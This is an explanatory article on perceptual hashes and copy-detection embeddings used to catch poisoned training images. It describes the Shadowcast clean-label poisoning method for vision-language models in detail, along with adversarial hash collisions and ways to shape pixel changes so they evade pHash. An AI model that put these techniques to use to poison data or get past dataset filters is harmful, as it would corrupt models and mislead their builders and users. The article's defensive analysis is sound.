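# Perceptual hashing and near-duplicate detection against poisoned training images

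## Image fingerprints, near-duplicates and poisoned images

An image fingerprint is a short code computed from a picture so that pictures that look alike get the same or nearly the same code. People who assemble training data for image models use fingerprints to find copies among millions or billions of files, to keep out known unwanted pictures, and to check that a picture fetched from the web is still the one that was catalogued. These tasks are harder when an attacker has altered some of the pictures.

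Suppose a news site publishes a photo of Joe Biden as a JPEG, and a second site re-compresses it to save space. An attacker takes a third copy and changes its pixels very slightly, in a pattern calculated to mislead a model that trains on it. The three files look alike on a screen. Their SHA-256 values differ because they depend on every byte of the file. Their 64-bit perceptual hashes are identical because they depend on the coarse pattern of light and dark. Comparing perceptual hashes therefore groups the files as one picture, but neither type of hash shows which copy is poisoned.

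Half of that example is based on measurement. In *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, McKeown and Buchanan (2022) re-saved 250,000 Flickr photos as heavily compressed JPEGs (quality 30) and found that 83.9% kept exactly the same pHash, a widely used 64-bit perceptual hash. The poisoned copy's unchanged hash is an assumption, though a reasonable one, because perceptual hashes are designed to ignore small changes. It still needs to be confirmed by measurement.

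### Exact and approximate matching

A cryptographic hash, such as SHA-256, is a short value computed from the exact bytes of a file. If one pixel in an image changes from brightness 200 to 201, the new hash looks nothing like the old one. Software publishers post hashes beside their downloads so that users can recompute them and check that the files arrived unchanged. *Linking Multi-Site Sex Ad Data at the Individual Level* (2025), which matches advertisements across websites for counter-trafficking work, describes this use.

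This strictness is a drawback for finding copies of pictures. *Poisoned-MRAG* (2025) reports a test on a retrieval corpus, the collection of images and texts that a question-answering system searches for evidence. The defence removed files with repeated SHA-256 values. This badly weakened an attack that had planted the same picture several times, but it did not change the success rates of an attack that had perturbed each picture individually, because the planted files contained no exact duplicates. The test did not use a training set, but SHA-256 works the same way on one.

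A perceptual hash is a short code that represents how an image looks, and it should change little or not at all when the image is slightly altered. For example, a photo and the smaller copy that a messaging app sends will usually have the same hash. Perceptual hashes are meant to catch near-duplicates, which are images that differ only by small edits such as compression, resizing or cropping. A product photo with a logo added in the corner is a near-duplicate of the original, but a photo of the same product from a different angle is not.

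Two hashes that differ a little still carry information, so a matching program needs a measure of how much they differ. The usual one is the Hamming distance, the number of bit positions at which two hashes disagree. The strings 10110010 and 10010011 disagree in the third and eighth positions, so their distance is 2. For 64-bit hashes $H_1$ and $H_2$, *PhishSnap* (2025), a system that recognises phishing pages from screenshots, writes it as

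$$d = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \left(H_1[i] \oplus H_2[i]\right)$$

where $\oplus$ gives 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they agree. If two pictures have nothing to do with each other, each bit is roughly a coin toss, and the distance should come out near half the length of the hash. It does. Across about 50 million random pairs, McKeown and Buchanan's figures for pHash work out to an average of 31 bits out of 64. Between a photo and its compressed copy the average was about a third of one bit.

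The matching threshold is the distance or similarity at which a program counts two images as the same. With a threshold of 8 bits, hashes that differ in 5 positions match and hashes that differ in 12 do not. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) describes matching in terms of a reference image, a query image, a function that scores how similar their hashes are, and a threshold $\tau$ for the score. The mathematics does not determine the threshold, so developers usually choose it based on results on validation data, as *PhishSnap*'s developers did.

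In McKeown and Buchanan's tests, trimming 5% from each side of a photo changed its pHash by about 11 bits on average, while the closest pair of random images differed by only 6. A threshold loose enough to catch the typical cropped copy will therefore also treat some unrelated images as duplicates. Mirroring changed the hash even more, and a photo and its mirror image were on average as far apart as two random photos.

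For this reason many dataset builders add a copy-detection embedding, a vector (an ordered list of numbers) from a neural network trained to place edited copies of one picture close together. In *MONET*, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) used both tools on an open dataset of 103.8 million image–text pairs. They used pHash to find copies that differed only in compression or scaling. For crops, flips, colour shifts and watermarks they used SSCD, an embedding of 512 numbers, and compared vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and falls as they diverge. Their threshold was 0.75. When they inspected pairs on either side of it by hand, they found near-duplicates above it and pictures that were only related below it, such as different frames from one series. In the rest of this section, "fingerprint" means either a perceptual hash or a copy-detection embedding.

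### How an attacker makes a clean-label poisoned image

A poisoned image is a training image altered so that a model trained on it learns something the attacker chose. The unaltered picture is its clean original. The crudest poisoning changes only the caption, such as labelling photos of Donald Trump as Joe Biden, and anyone who looks at the image and caption together can catch it. In the more restrictive clean-label attack, according to *CBV* (2026), the attacker must leave the clean sample's label unchanged and may alter only the image.

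The standard demonstration of poisoning for vision-language models, which take in pictures and answer in text, is *Shadowcast*. In it, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model answer "Joe Biden" when shown ordinary photos of Trump. In such a model, a vision encoder turns the picture into a list of numbers, its features, and a language model writes text from those features. The method exploits the fact that the language model never receives the pixels directly. If two pictures have nearly the same features, the language model has little to tell them apart by, however different they look to a person.

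The attacker starts with a real photo of Biden. An existing model writes a caption for it, and a second language model rewrites the caption so that it mentions Biden by name. So far everything is honest. The attacker then picks a photo of Trump and adjusts the pixels of the Biden photo to bring its features as close as possible to those of the Trump photo:

$$\min_{x_p} \; \lVert F(x_p) - F(x_o) \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x_p - x_d \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

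Here $x_d$ is the clean Biden photo, $x_o$ the Trump photo, $x_p$ the poisoned result and $F$ the vision encoder. The left-hand side is the distance between two sets of features. The condition on the right caps how far any pixel value may move, and Xu and colleagues set the cap $\epsilon$ at 8/255. Colour values in an ordinary image file run from 0 to 255, so no value changes by more than 8, or about 3% of the range. The search takes 2,000 small steps. Each step shifts the pixels in the direction that reduces the feature distance, then trims any change that exceeds the cap. The search took 86 seconds per picture on one graphics card.

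The finished picture still shows Biden and the caption still describes him, so a human reviewer sees nothing wrong. But the encoder produces features for the picture that resemble those of a Trump photo. During fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset), the encoder stayed fixed and the language model learned from these pairs to write about Biden when it received Trump-like features. An unaltered photo of Trump then produces the same response, so the attacker does not need to alter the pictures that users later show to the model.

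The attack required few poisoned samples. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5, an open model, on 3,500 clean image–text pairs plus a varying number of poisoned ones. With 30 poisoned samples, the attack succeeded more than 60% of the time. With 50, about 1.4% of the dataset, the success rate passed 95% in the task involving Trump and Biden, and 80% in a second task, which aimed to make the model mistake a car's check-engine light for a low-fuel light. Scores on two general benchmarks hardly changed, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the attack. The method also worked for longer, more persuasive answers, such as describing junk food as nutritious.

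These numbers come from small fine-tuning runs on a model that is now old. Fifty pictures would be about 0.00005% of the hundred million in *MONET*, and the experiments do not show what effect so small a share would have. They do show that a harmful picture can pass for a normal one, and that fifty such pictures take only a little over an hour to compute. When Xu and colleagues applied JPEG compression to every training image before training, the attack still worked in three of its four tasks. This matters for the choice of fingerprint, because the poison can survive the kind of edit that perceptual hashes are designed to tolerate.

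*DPOison-VL* (Jian and Yang, 2026) extends clean-label poisoning to preference tuning, in which a model learns from pairs of answers marked as better and worse. It reports success rates of up to 98% with 2% of the data poisoned, under the same 8/255 cap.

### What dataset builders match images for

Image fingerprints are most commonly used for deduplication. The dataset builder finds groups of duplicates and removes either all the copies in each group or all but one, because repeated pictures skew the data and make a model more likely to memorise them. If the builder keeps one copy, a keep rule determines which. Aubin and colleagues kept the copy with the highest resolution and aesthetic score. This is a sensible way to select for picture quality, but it doesn't check whether somebody has tampered with the pixels.

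A blocklist holds the fingerprints of known unwanted images, and the builder compares each new image's fingerprint against it. According to McKeown and Buchanan, blocklists usually target child sexual abuse material, extremist material and copyright infringement. Evasion means altering a copy of a listed image until its fingerprint no longer matches the original's.

Many large image datasets circulate as lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the images separately, sometimes years after the list was compiled. Whoever controls an address by then can serve a different file, so users need to check each download against a hash stored with the list. A SHA-256 check rejects both the poisoned copy of the Biden photo and the harmless re-compressed one, while a perceptual hash check accepts the re-compressed copy and very likely the poisoned one too.

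One of the two ways matching goes wrong is that **a poisoned image is accepted as its original**. The fingerprint is working as intended here, because it checks whether two files show the same picture, and they do. The attacker doesn't need to know which fingerprint the dataset builder uses, or even that the builder uses one. In an integrity check, the poisoned file takes the place of the clean one. In deduplication, the two files are grouped together, and the rule for choosing which to keep may well retain the poisoned one. If the clean original was never in the dataset, there is no group for deduplication to act on.

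A stricter threshold is a poor remedy. In the example of the three files, the poisoned copy is at distance 0 from the original, so any threshold that admits exact matches also admits the poisoned copy. Even if the distance were 1 or 2 bits, a threshold strict enough to exclude the poisoned copy would also make the builder discard many harmless compressed copies.

The other failure is that **an image is matched to an unrelated one**. This can happen by chance, when two visibly different, unmanipulated pictures have matching fingerprints. The frequency of these natural collisions depends heavily on the algorithm. Wavehash, one of the algorithms McKeown and Buchanan tested, gave the same hash to 5,527 pictures out of a million. Deduplicating by that hash would discard thousands of pictures that had no duplicate.

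An attacker can also construct a collision deliberately, by altering a picture so that its fingerprint matches that of a different picture. Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer (2020), in *Adversarial collision attacks on image hashing functions*, showed that an attacker who knows how the hash works can produce exact collisions with minuscule changes, for nearly every pair of images and every type of hash they tried. They point out that an attacker could use such pictures to corrupt the lookup table of a duplicate-detection service. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021) describes how to force collisions in NeuralHash, Apple's neural-network hash for recognising child abuse images. A builder can reduce natural collisions with a longer hash or a stricter threshold, but a stricter threshold doesn't stop an exact constructed collision, because the distance between the fingerprints is already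 0.

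## How the common image fingerprints are computed

Most fingerprinting programs reduce a picture to a small standard size, calculate numbers that describe it, and turn those numbers into a short code. The methods differ mainly in what they calculate. pHash and PDQ measure broad patterns of light and dark, PhotoDNA measures edges, and NeuralHash and SSCD pass the picture through a neural network.

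### pHash step by step

pHash starts by discarding colour. It combines each pixel's red, green and blue values into one brightness value, typically with the weights 0.299, 0.587 and 0.114. A pure red of 200 and a pure green of 102 both come out at about 60, so from this point on a red shirt and a dark green one can have the same values.

The program then shrinks the picture to 32 × 32 pixels. For a 1920 × 1080 photo, each pixel of the small version represents roughly 2,025 original pixels. If the program averages each block, raising the brightness of one original pixel from 200 to 201 changes one small pixel by about 0.0005 of a brightness level. Some versions smooth the picture before shrinking it. Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), a technical paper from the UK communications regulator, describes a version that replaces each pixel with the mean of the 7 × 7 square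 around it.

Next comes the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which rewrites the 1,024 brightness values as 1,024 weights on wave patterns. The slowest waves are broad, such as a picture that is light on the left and fades to dark on the right. The fastest are stripes and checks one pixel wide. Adding up all the waves, each multiplied by its weight, gives back the 32 × 32 picture exactly. The transform therefore loses nothing, but it does separate the coarse content from the fine. Apart from constant scale factors, the weight, or coefficient, of each wave is

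$$C(u,v)=\sum_{x=0}^{31}\sum_{y=0}^{31} p(x,y)\,\cos\frac{(2x+1)u\pi}{64}\,\cos\frac{(2y+1)v\pi}{64}$$

where $p(x,y)$ is the brightness of a pixel, and $u$ and $v$ count the half-waves that fit across and down the picture.

For example, a row of four pixels with brightness values 200, 180, 60 and 40 has the coefficients 480, 194, 0 and −50. The 480 is the sum of the brightness values. The 194 is large and positive because the row runs from light to dark. Reversing the row would change the coefficients to 480, −194, 0 and 50.

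pHash keeps only an 8 × 8 block of the lowest frequencies, 64 coefficients out of 1,024, and drops the other 960. It then finds the median of the 64 and sets each bit to 1 if its coefficient is above the median and to 0 if not. The table below does this with eight invented coefficients instead of 64.

| Version of the picture | Coefficients | Median | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 310, −42, 18, 95, −7, −120, 33, 4 | 11 | 10110010 |
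| Re-compressed | 308, −45, 16, 97, −5, −118, 30, 6 | 11 | 10110010 |
| With a logo added | 310, −42, 9, 95, −7, −120, 33, 15 | 12 | 10010011 |

Compression changed every coefficient, but none crossed the median, so the bits are the same. The logo pushed one coefficient below the median and another above it, which gives a Hamming distance of 2. The bits don't record how far a coefficient is from the median, so 310 and 33 both become 1.

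Since the median splits the coefficients in half, a pHash has as many 1s as 0s, unless some coefficients tie. Any bit that changes from 1 to 0 needs another that changes from 0 to 1, so the distance between two such hashes is always even. In practice, a threshold of 7 bits accepts the same pairs as a threshold of 6.

Programs called pHash do not all compute the same hash. The documentation of *imghash 2.0.0*, a software library, specifies a comparison with the median, while Ofcom describes a comparison with the average. In the example, the 310 raises the average of the original's coefficients to 36.4, so using the average would give the bits 10010000. Ofcom's version also leaves out the lowest row and column of frequencies, and some programs skip the smoothing. Anyone who stores hashes therefore needs to record which program and settings produced them, and to use the same ones for every later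 comparison.

The arithmetic explains several of pHash's strengths. Adding 20 to every pixel changes only $C(0,0)$, the overall brightness, so at most a bit or two can change. Multiplying every pixel by 1.2 multiplies all the coefficients and their median by 1.2, and every bit stays as it was. (Both hold only until pixels reach the maximum of 255.)

It also explains why the hash fails on mirrored pictures. Mirroring leaves the even-numbered waves unchanged and reverses the sign of the odd-numbered ones, as in the row of four pixels. Half of the waves in the block are odd in the direction of the flip, so if the median is near zero, about 32 of the 64 bits should change. McKeown and Buchanan measured an average of 31.4. Their distances for mirrored pairs also varied about half as much as those for random pairs (a standard deviation of 2.2 bits against 4.2), which makes sense if mirroring changes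 roughly the same half of the bits each time. To catch mirrored copies, a builder can hash each picture and its mirror image and search for both.

Two simpler hashes don't use the DCT. Average hash (aHash) shrinks the picture to 8 × 8 pixels and compares each pixel with the mean. Difference hash (dHash) shrinks it to 9 × 8 and compares each pixel with its neighbour in the same row. According to Ofcom, dHash is slower than aHash but withstands more alteration, and pHash is slower and more resilient than either.

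### PDQ and PhotoDNA

PDQ is similar to pHash but produces a longer hash, of 256 bits. According to Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019), pHash inspired PDQ, but the company built it from scratch as a separate algorithm. PDQ averages the greyscale image down to 64 × 64 pixels, applies the DCT, keeps a 16 × 16 block of low-frequency coefficients, and compares each coefficient with the median to get one bit.

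The extra bits make it easier to tell unrelated pictures apart. For two unrelated hashes of $n$ independent bits, the distance averages $n/2$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n}/2$. This gives 32 ± 4 bits for pHash and 128 ± 8 for PDQ. McKeown and Buchanan measured similar standard deviations of 4.2 and 8.2 bits. PDQ's developers suggest a threshold of about 30 bits, which is 12 standard deviations below the average for unrelated pictures. pHash's *Design & Validation* page suggests 22 bits out of 64. On McKeown and Buchanan's figures, that is little more than 2 standard deviations below the average, and one or two in every hundred unrelated pairs would match, which makes the threshold useless for a dataset of millions.

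A longer hash also has more bits that can change. After heavy JPEG compression, only 23.4% of photos kept the same PDQ hash, compared with 83.9% for pHash, although the average change was under 1% of the bits for both. Testing PDQ hashes for equality will therefore miss most of these compressed copies, but allowing a distance of 30 will find nearly all of them.

Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019), in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, tested PDQ on 225,887 images from Australian police investigations. They used the threshold of 30:

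- When they converted pictures to another file format, 99.96% stayed within the threshold and about 95% did not change at all. None changed by exactly 1 bit, because PDQ also splits its coefficients at the median.
- Thumbnails 256 pixels long nearly always matched their originals. Thumbnails 32 pixels long were unreliable.
- Added text usually changed fewer than 10 bits, but an opaque logo a quarter as large as the picture's shorter side caused just over half of the pictures to miss.
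- Cropping away less than 5% of a picture was enough to pass the threshold, and at around 20% the distances approached those of unrelated pictures. Rotation by more than about 5 degrees had a similar effect.

PDQ can produce additional hashes for rotated and flipped versions of a picture. In the cropping test, these reduced the closest distance to about 57 bits on average, so they would help only with a threshold of nearly 60. Dalins and colleagues warn that this would produce more false matches and slow searches.

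Microsoft and Dartmouth College developed PhotoDNA, which is older than PDQ, in 2009 to recognise child sexual abuse images. Microsoft licenses it to eligible organisations but has not published the design, so public descriptions come from outsiders. According to Ofcom, the program divides a picture into squares and measures the approximate strength of the edges (places where brightness changes sharply) in each one. The output is 144 bytes, or 1,152 bits, according to imgkey's *Perceptual hashing*, an unsigned web page and not a strong source.

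Programs compare PhotoDNA hashes number by number, with the L1 distance (the sum of the absolute differences) or the L2 distance (the square root of the sum of the squared differences). For the short lists 10, 20, 30 and 12, 20, 25, the L1 distance is 7 and the L2 distance is about 5.4. Hamming distance would work poorly because each byte encodes a number from 0 to 255, and numbers close in value can differ in many bits. For example, 127 and 128 are 01111111 and 10000000 in binary, which differ in all eight bits.

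### NeuralHash and SSCD

For NeuralHash, Apple trained a convolutional neural network, which applies small filters across a picture and combines their results over larger and larger areas. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* gives the details, based partly on a copy of the network extracted from a Mac. The program resizes the picture to 360 × 360 pixels and keeps its colours. The network, which has 1.8 million adjustable numbers, then turns the picture into a vector of 128 numbers.

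Apple used contrastive training, which adjusted the network until it gave similar vectors for each training picture and an edited copy of it, such as a scaled or cropped version. The same training made the vectors dissimilar for two different pictures. Apple has not published the training data or the full training settings.

The last step turns the vector $z$ into 96 bits. The program multiplies it by a fixed matrix $B$ and looks only at the signs of the results:

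$$y = Bz, \qquad h_i = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } y_i > 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Each row of $B$ defines a plane through the space of vectors, and each bit records which side of that plane the picture's vector is on. Suppose the vectors had only two numbers and the rows of $B$ were (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −2). A picture at (3, 1) gives 3, 1 and 1, so its hash is 111. A lightly edited copy at (2.8, 1.2) gives 2.8, 1.2 and 0.4, so its hash is still 111. An unrelated picture at (−2, 3) gives −2, 3 and −8, so its hash is 010. A copy that moved a little further, to (2.2, 1.3), would cross the third plane, and its hash would be 110.

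SSCD, short for Self-Supervised Copy Detection, also uses a network but leaves out the conversion to bits. The cosine similarity between two of its 512-number vectors, $a$ and $b$, is

$$\text{sim}(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

Keeping the full numbers avoids the abrupt jump at a plane, since a small movement of the vector always means a small change in similarity. But it requires much more storage. At 32 bits per number, an SSCD vector takes 2,048 bytes, while a pHash takes 8. For the 103.8 million pictures in *MONET*, the SSCD vectors would take about 213 gigabytes and the pHashes less than one.

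### What each fingerprint tolerates

The percentages in the table are the average share of bits that changed in McKeown and Buchanan's tests. Unrelated pictures differ in about 50% of their bits. Cropping removed 5% from each side, the border was black and 30 pixels wide, and the thumbnails were 96 pixels across. The entries for SSCD come from Aubin and colleagues, who judged pairs by eye. In each row, the line between a tolerated change and a broken match is approximate because it depends on the threshold.

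| Fingerprint | Input | Output | Distance measure | Changes tolerated | Changes that break the match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pHash | Grey, 32 × 32 | 64 bits | Hamming | Enlarging 0.2%, JPEG compression 0.5%, thumbnail 2.5% | Watermark 12%, crop 17%, border 27%, mirroring 49% |
| PDQ | Grey, 64 × 64 | 256 bits | Hamming | JPEG compression 0.9%, enlarging 2.4%, thumbnail 7%, many small watermarks 10% | Crop 33%, border 39%, mirroring 50% |
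| PhotoDNA | Unpublished | 1,152 bits (144 bytes) | L1 or L2 | By design, resizing and minor colour changes | Not tested: McKeown and Buchanan had no ready access to it |
| NeuralHash | Colour, 360 × 360 | 96 bits | Hamming | Enlarging 0.4%, JPEG compression 0.8%, watermark 6%, crop 6%, border 8%, thumbnail 8% | Mirroring 28% |
| SSCD | Colour | 512 numbers | Cosine similarity | Crops, flips, colour shifts, watermarks | Replacing the picture with another frame from the same series |

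For almost every combination of hash and edit, McKeown and Buchanan found at least one photo whose hash changed drastically, which average results don't show. JPEG compression alone changed 30 of the 64 bits in one photo's pHash.

### Why a fingerprint has to discard information

A perceptual hash tolerates a change to an image by discarding the information that the change affects. A hash that stays the same after compression has to leave out the fine texture that compression alters, and one that stays the same after cropping has to leave out where things are in the frame. The calculation does not depend on why the image was changed, so a deliberate alteration confined to the discarded information has as little effect as an accidental one.

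pHash first discards colour, then any detail that averages out when the picture shrinks to 32 × 32 pixels. Dropping the higher frequencies removes most detail narrower than about an eighth of the picture's width, or 240 pixels in a photo 1,920 pixels wide. The median comparison then removes the strength of each remaining wave. These steps reduce an uncompressed photo of that size from about 50 million bits to 64. PDQ loses the same kinds of information but keeps patterns about half as wide as the narrowest ones pHash keeps.

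PhotoDNA's edge measurements record roughly how much edge each square contains, so they presumably lose the edge's exact position within the square. What NeuralHash and SSCD discard is harder to state, because it is determined by training rather than a written rule. Aubin and colleagues show pairs of images with swapped backgrounds that SSCD still rated as highly similar, so to that extent it discards the background. This helps in finding edited copies, but a builder who wants to keep images of the same product on two different backgrounds may lose one of them.

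The information left in a perceptual hash can still reveal something about the picture. Ofcom reports that researchers have used machine learning to work backwards from a hash to candidate pictures, some of which looked similar to the original. They could not fully recover the original file, because a great many pictures share each hash.

### Why hand-designed and learned fingerprints fail on different pictures

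A hand-designed hash fails when its formula is sensitive to a change that a person would overlook. For pHash and PDQ, this is mostly a change in position, because the waves they compare the image with are fixed to the frame. A 5% crop moves the content near the edges by about 5% of the picture's width, and a half-wave of PDQ's finest pattern is only about 6% wide. Light areas move from the positive half of a wave to the negative half, and the coefficients change sign. Aubin and colleagues attribute pHash's trouble with crops and flips to its keeping only the lowest frequencies, but the fixed waves are a more basic cause. The missing frequencies can't be the whole reason, because PDQ keeps four times as many coefficients, yet does no better on flips and much worse on crops.

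Shared features in the same position can also make the hashes of unrelated images more similar. When McKeown and Buchanan put the same black border on unrelated photos, the average pHash distance between them fell from 31.4 bits to 27.4, because the border became part of each photo's coarse pattern. NeuralHash distances hardly changed.

Pictures with little coarse structure are another weak point. In a nearly blank image, almost all the coefficients are close to zero, so the median is too, and slight compression noise can push several coefficients across it. PDQ therefore reports a quality score with each hash, which a builder can use to set aside pictures too uniform to match reliably. Weak points vary even among hand-designed hashes. McKeown and Buchanan cite earlier work in which pHash had trouble with fractals and repeated patterns, while Blockhash, which uses the average brightness of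 blocks, had trouble with plain backgrounds and smooth gradients.

A learned fingerprint depends on the pictures and edits used to train its network. Apple trained NeuralHash's network on edited copies of images, and the usual edits are scaling and cropping. A crop changes only 6% of NeuralHash's bits, compared with 17% of pHash's, but shrinking an image to a thumbnail changes 8% of NeuralHash's bits and 2.5% of pHash's. pHash probably does better on thumbnails because a 96-pixel thumbnail still contains all the detail it uses for its 32 × 32 grid, whereas NeuralHash has to enlarge the thumbnail to 360 × 360, so its network receives a blurred picture.

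Failures of a learned hash are also harder to predict. Mirroring an image changes close to half the bits of nearly every pHash. With NeuralHash, it changes an average of 27 bits out of 96, but the standard deviation is 12, so some mirrored photos have hashes close to those of their originals while others have hashes that look unrelated. No formula predicts which photos will keep a similar hash, or how the hash will behave on kinds of picture that may have been rare in training, such as scanned documents or line drawings. A builder whose dataset contains many of these should test the fingerprint on a sample first.

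The two kinds of fingerprint have different weaknesses, so using both can partly compensate for the weaknesses of each. McKeown and Buchanan note that, in Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer's experiments, attacks made for a hand-designed hash did not work well against a neural network, and vice versa. Defeating both at once is harder for an attacker, though it may still be possible.

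## What a poisoning perturbation does to a fingerprint

If poisoning changes each pixel of a picture by at most 8 grey levels, the pHash usually stays the same, because shrinking the picture averages out most of the changes. An attacker who wants a different hash can often get one within the same limit by arranging the changes in another pattern.

### From pixel changes to hash bits

Take a picture of 336 × 336 pixels, the size that LLaVA-1.5's vision encoder accepts. Suppose an attacker raises or lowers the brightness of every pixel by 8, the cap that Xu and colleagues set in Shadowcast, and tosses a coin for the direction at each pixel. pHash shrinks the picture to 32 × 32, so each cell of the small picture averages a square 10.5 pixels wide, or about 110 pixels. Roughly half of those pixels went up and half went down, and most of the change cancels. What remains in each cell has a standard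 deviation of

$$\sigma = \frac{8}{\sqrt{110.25}} \approx 0.76$$

grey levels. If the red, green and blue values change independently of one another, the conversion to grey cancels some more and the figure drops to about 0.51.

The DCT comes next, and it is easiest to follow with orthonormal scaling. The squared coefficients then have the same sum as the squared cells, and independent noise of 0.76 per cell becomes independent noise of 0.76 per coefficient.

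A bit can change only if two coefficients swap places across the median, so changes are more likely when coefficients are crowded around it. With noise of this size, two coefficients 1 level apart would swap about 18% of the time, and two 3 levels apart about 0.3% of the time. In the previous section's example of eight coefficients, the two nearest the median were 18 and 4. That gap of 14 is 13 standard deviations wide, so a swap is extremely unlikely.

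JPEG compression offers a rough check. At quality 30, with the usual settings, JPEG rounds the average brightness of each 8 × 8 block to steps of about 3.4 levels. In a 336-pixel picture, this shifts each cell by somewhat over half a level, not far from 0.76. McKeown and Buchanan found that 83.9% of their photos kept the same pHash at that quality. Their photos may have been larger, and more of the error averages out in a larger photo, so the share could be somewhat lower for small poisoned pictures.

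The same arithmetic works for the other hand-designed hashes. aHash averages squares 42 pixels wide, which reduces the noise to 0.19 levels. That fits an earlier test on 800 pictures, cited by McKeown and Buchanan, in which aHash typically changed the least under filters, noise and scaling. PDQ's cells are only 5.25 pixels wide, so the noise is 1.52 levels, but its larger grid also makes the coefficient of any given wave about twice as large. PDQ's main disadvantage is that it keeps finer waves, which pHash drops. Their coefficients are mostly small and close together, so a few of the 256 bits will probably change. For comparison, heavy JPEG compression changes two or three bits, and the suggested threshold for a match is about 30.

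### The same 8 levels in a coarse pattern

Most of a random perturbation falls outside the 64 coefficients that pHash uses. After pHash shrinks the image, the noise has a total size (the square root of the summed squares) of about 24, but the part that falls on those coefficients has a size of only about 6.

If the attacker moves whole areas of the picture up or down together, nothing cancels inside a cell. Each of the 1,024 cells can then move by the full 8 levels, for a total size of

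$$8 \times \sqrt{1024} = 8 \times 32 = 256$$

If the 64 coefficients share all of that equally, each moves by $256/\sqrt{64} = 32$ levels, about 42 times as far as under random noise.

No perturbation under the cap can do better. Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021), in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, prove a general limit for hashes based on the DCT. The step from the small picture to the 64 coefficients is multiplication by a matrix $A$ with orthonormal rows. Any perturbation $\delta$ of the small picture splits into a part built from the 64 waves that pHash keeps and a part built from the 960 that it drops. Multiplying by $A$ preserves the size of the first part and reduces the second to zero, so

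$$\lVert A\delta \rVert_2 \le \lVert \delta \rVert_2$$

and the two sides are equal only if $\delta$ contains none of the dropped waves.

In practice, 32 levels per coefficient is an upper limit, because a pattern that moves every cell by exactly 8 has sharp borders between its raised and lowered areas, and these require some of the fine waves. For a random mixture of the 64 coarse waves, about 80% of the size stays in those waves, or roughly 25 levels per coefficient. The pattern also determines which coefficients change. Brightening the whole picture by 8 has a total size of 256, but all of it goes into the overall brightness coefficient.

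The table shows both kinds of change applied to the eight invented coefficients. In the last row, the attacker moves the four coefficients nearest the median by 32 each.

| Version of the picture | Coefficients | Median | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 310, −42, 18, 95, −7, −120, 33, 4 | 11 | 10110010 |
| Random changes of ±8 | 310.5, −42.9, 17.2, 95.3, −6.4, −120.8, 33.9, 4.6 | 10.9 | 10110010 |
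| Coarse changes within ±8 | 310, −42, −14, 95, 25, −120, 1, 36 | 13 | 10011001 |

Half of the bits change in the last row. The attacker can't flip the bits for the coefficients at 310 and −120, but doesn't need to.

Real pictures are susceptible to this kind of attack. In *RD-PHash*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues measured the distance between each coefficient and the median, which they call the bit's margin. For both pHash and PDQ, a few bits had very large margins and most had small ones. When they attacked the hashes with a fixed budget, pictures with smaller margins tended to have more flipped bits, with rank correlations of 0.87 for pHash and 0.75 for PDQ. Only bits close to the median can flip, but how close they must be depends on the attack. Random noise can flip only the few bits within a level or two of the median, whereas much of the hash can be within range of a well-aimed perturbation.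 On 1,000 ordinary photos, they also found that both hashes remained reliable under noise, blur, JPEG compression and changes of brightness or contrast.

### Real poisons are not random noise

The coin-toss model simplifies by treating pixel changes as independent. Neighbouring changes need not be, because Xu and colleagues' search chooses each one for its effect on a vision encoder, and related changes cancel out less. The next table shows how much this could matter if the pixels in each small patch of the picture changed together.

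| Pattern of the ±8 changes | Typical shift of each pHash coefficient |
|---|---|
| Every pixel independent | 0.76 |
| Independent patches of 3 × 3 pixels | about 2.3 |
| Independent patches as large as a cell | about 8 |
| Coarse waves only, in equal shares | up to 32 |

It is uncertain where a real poison falls on this scale. Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, compared several ways of making adversarial images, which are pictures altered to make a trained model misclassify them. Some methods produced noise-like patterns and others more structured ones, and a single method produced different patterns for different classifiers. Shadowcast's poison also survived JPEG compression in three of four tasks, so at least part of it was probably coarser than single pixels. The true shift is therefore probably more than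 0.76. However, it would have to be many times larger to move a typical hash past a threshold of 6 or 8 bits, and there is no particular reason to expect an optimiser working only on the encoder to concentrate its changes in pHash's 64 waves.

Nobody seems to have published the hash distances between poisoned training images and their clean originals, so the evidence is indirect. *Defending against adversarial examples using perceptual image hashing* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) bases a defence for neural networks on the premise that perceptual hashes are robust to adversarial perturbations. That premise agrees with the calculation. So does the fact that the attacks Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer made for a neural network had only a weak effect on hand-designed hashes. A dataset builder can reasonably assume that a poisoned image will match its original under pHash or PDQ unless whoever poisoned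 it also targeted the hash, but should treat this as an estimate.

### Copy-detection embeddings

This arithmetic does not apply to SSCD or NeuralHash. Their networks take inputs much larger than 32 × 32 pixels, so no averaging step removes the fine changes first.

Random changes still tend to cancel inside a network. Suppose one number in an embedding is roughly a weighted sum of the picture's $n$ colour values. The effect of random changes grows with $\sqrt{n}$, but if an attacker matches each change to the sign of its weight, the changes all add up and their effect grows with $n$. A 336 × 336 colour picture has 338,688 values, so the attacker's changes can have several hundred times the effect of random ones.

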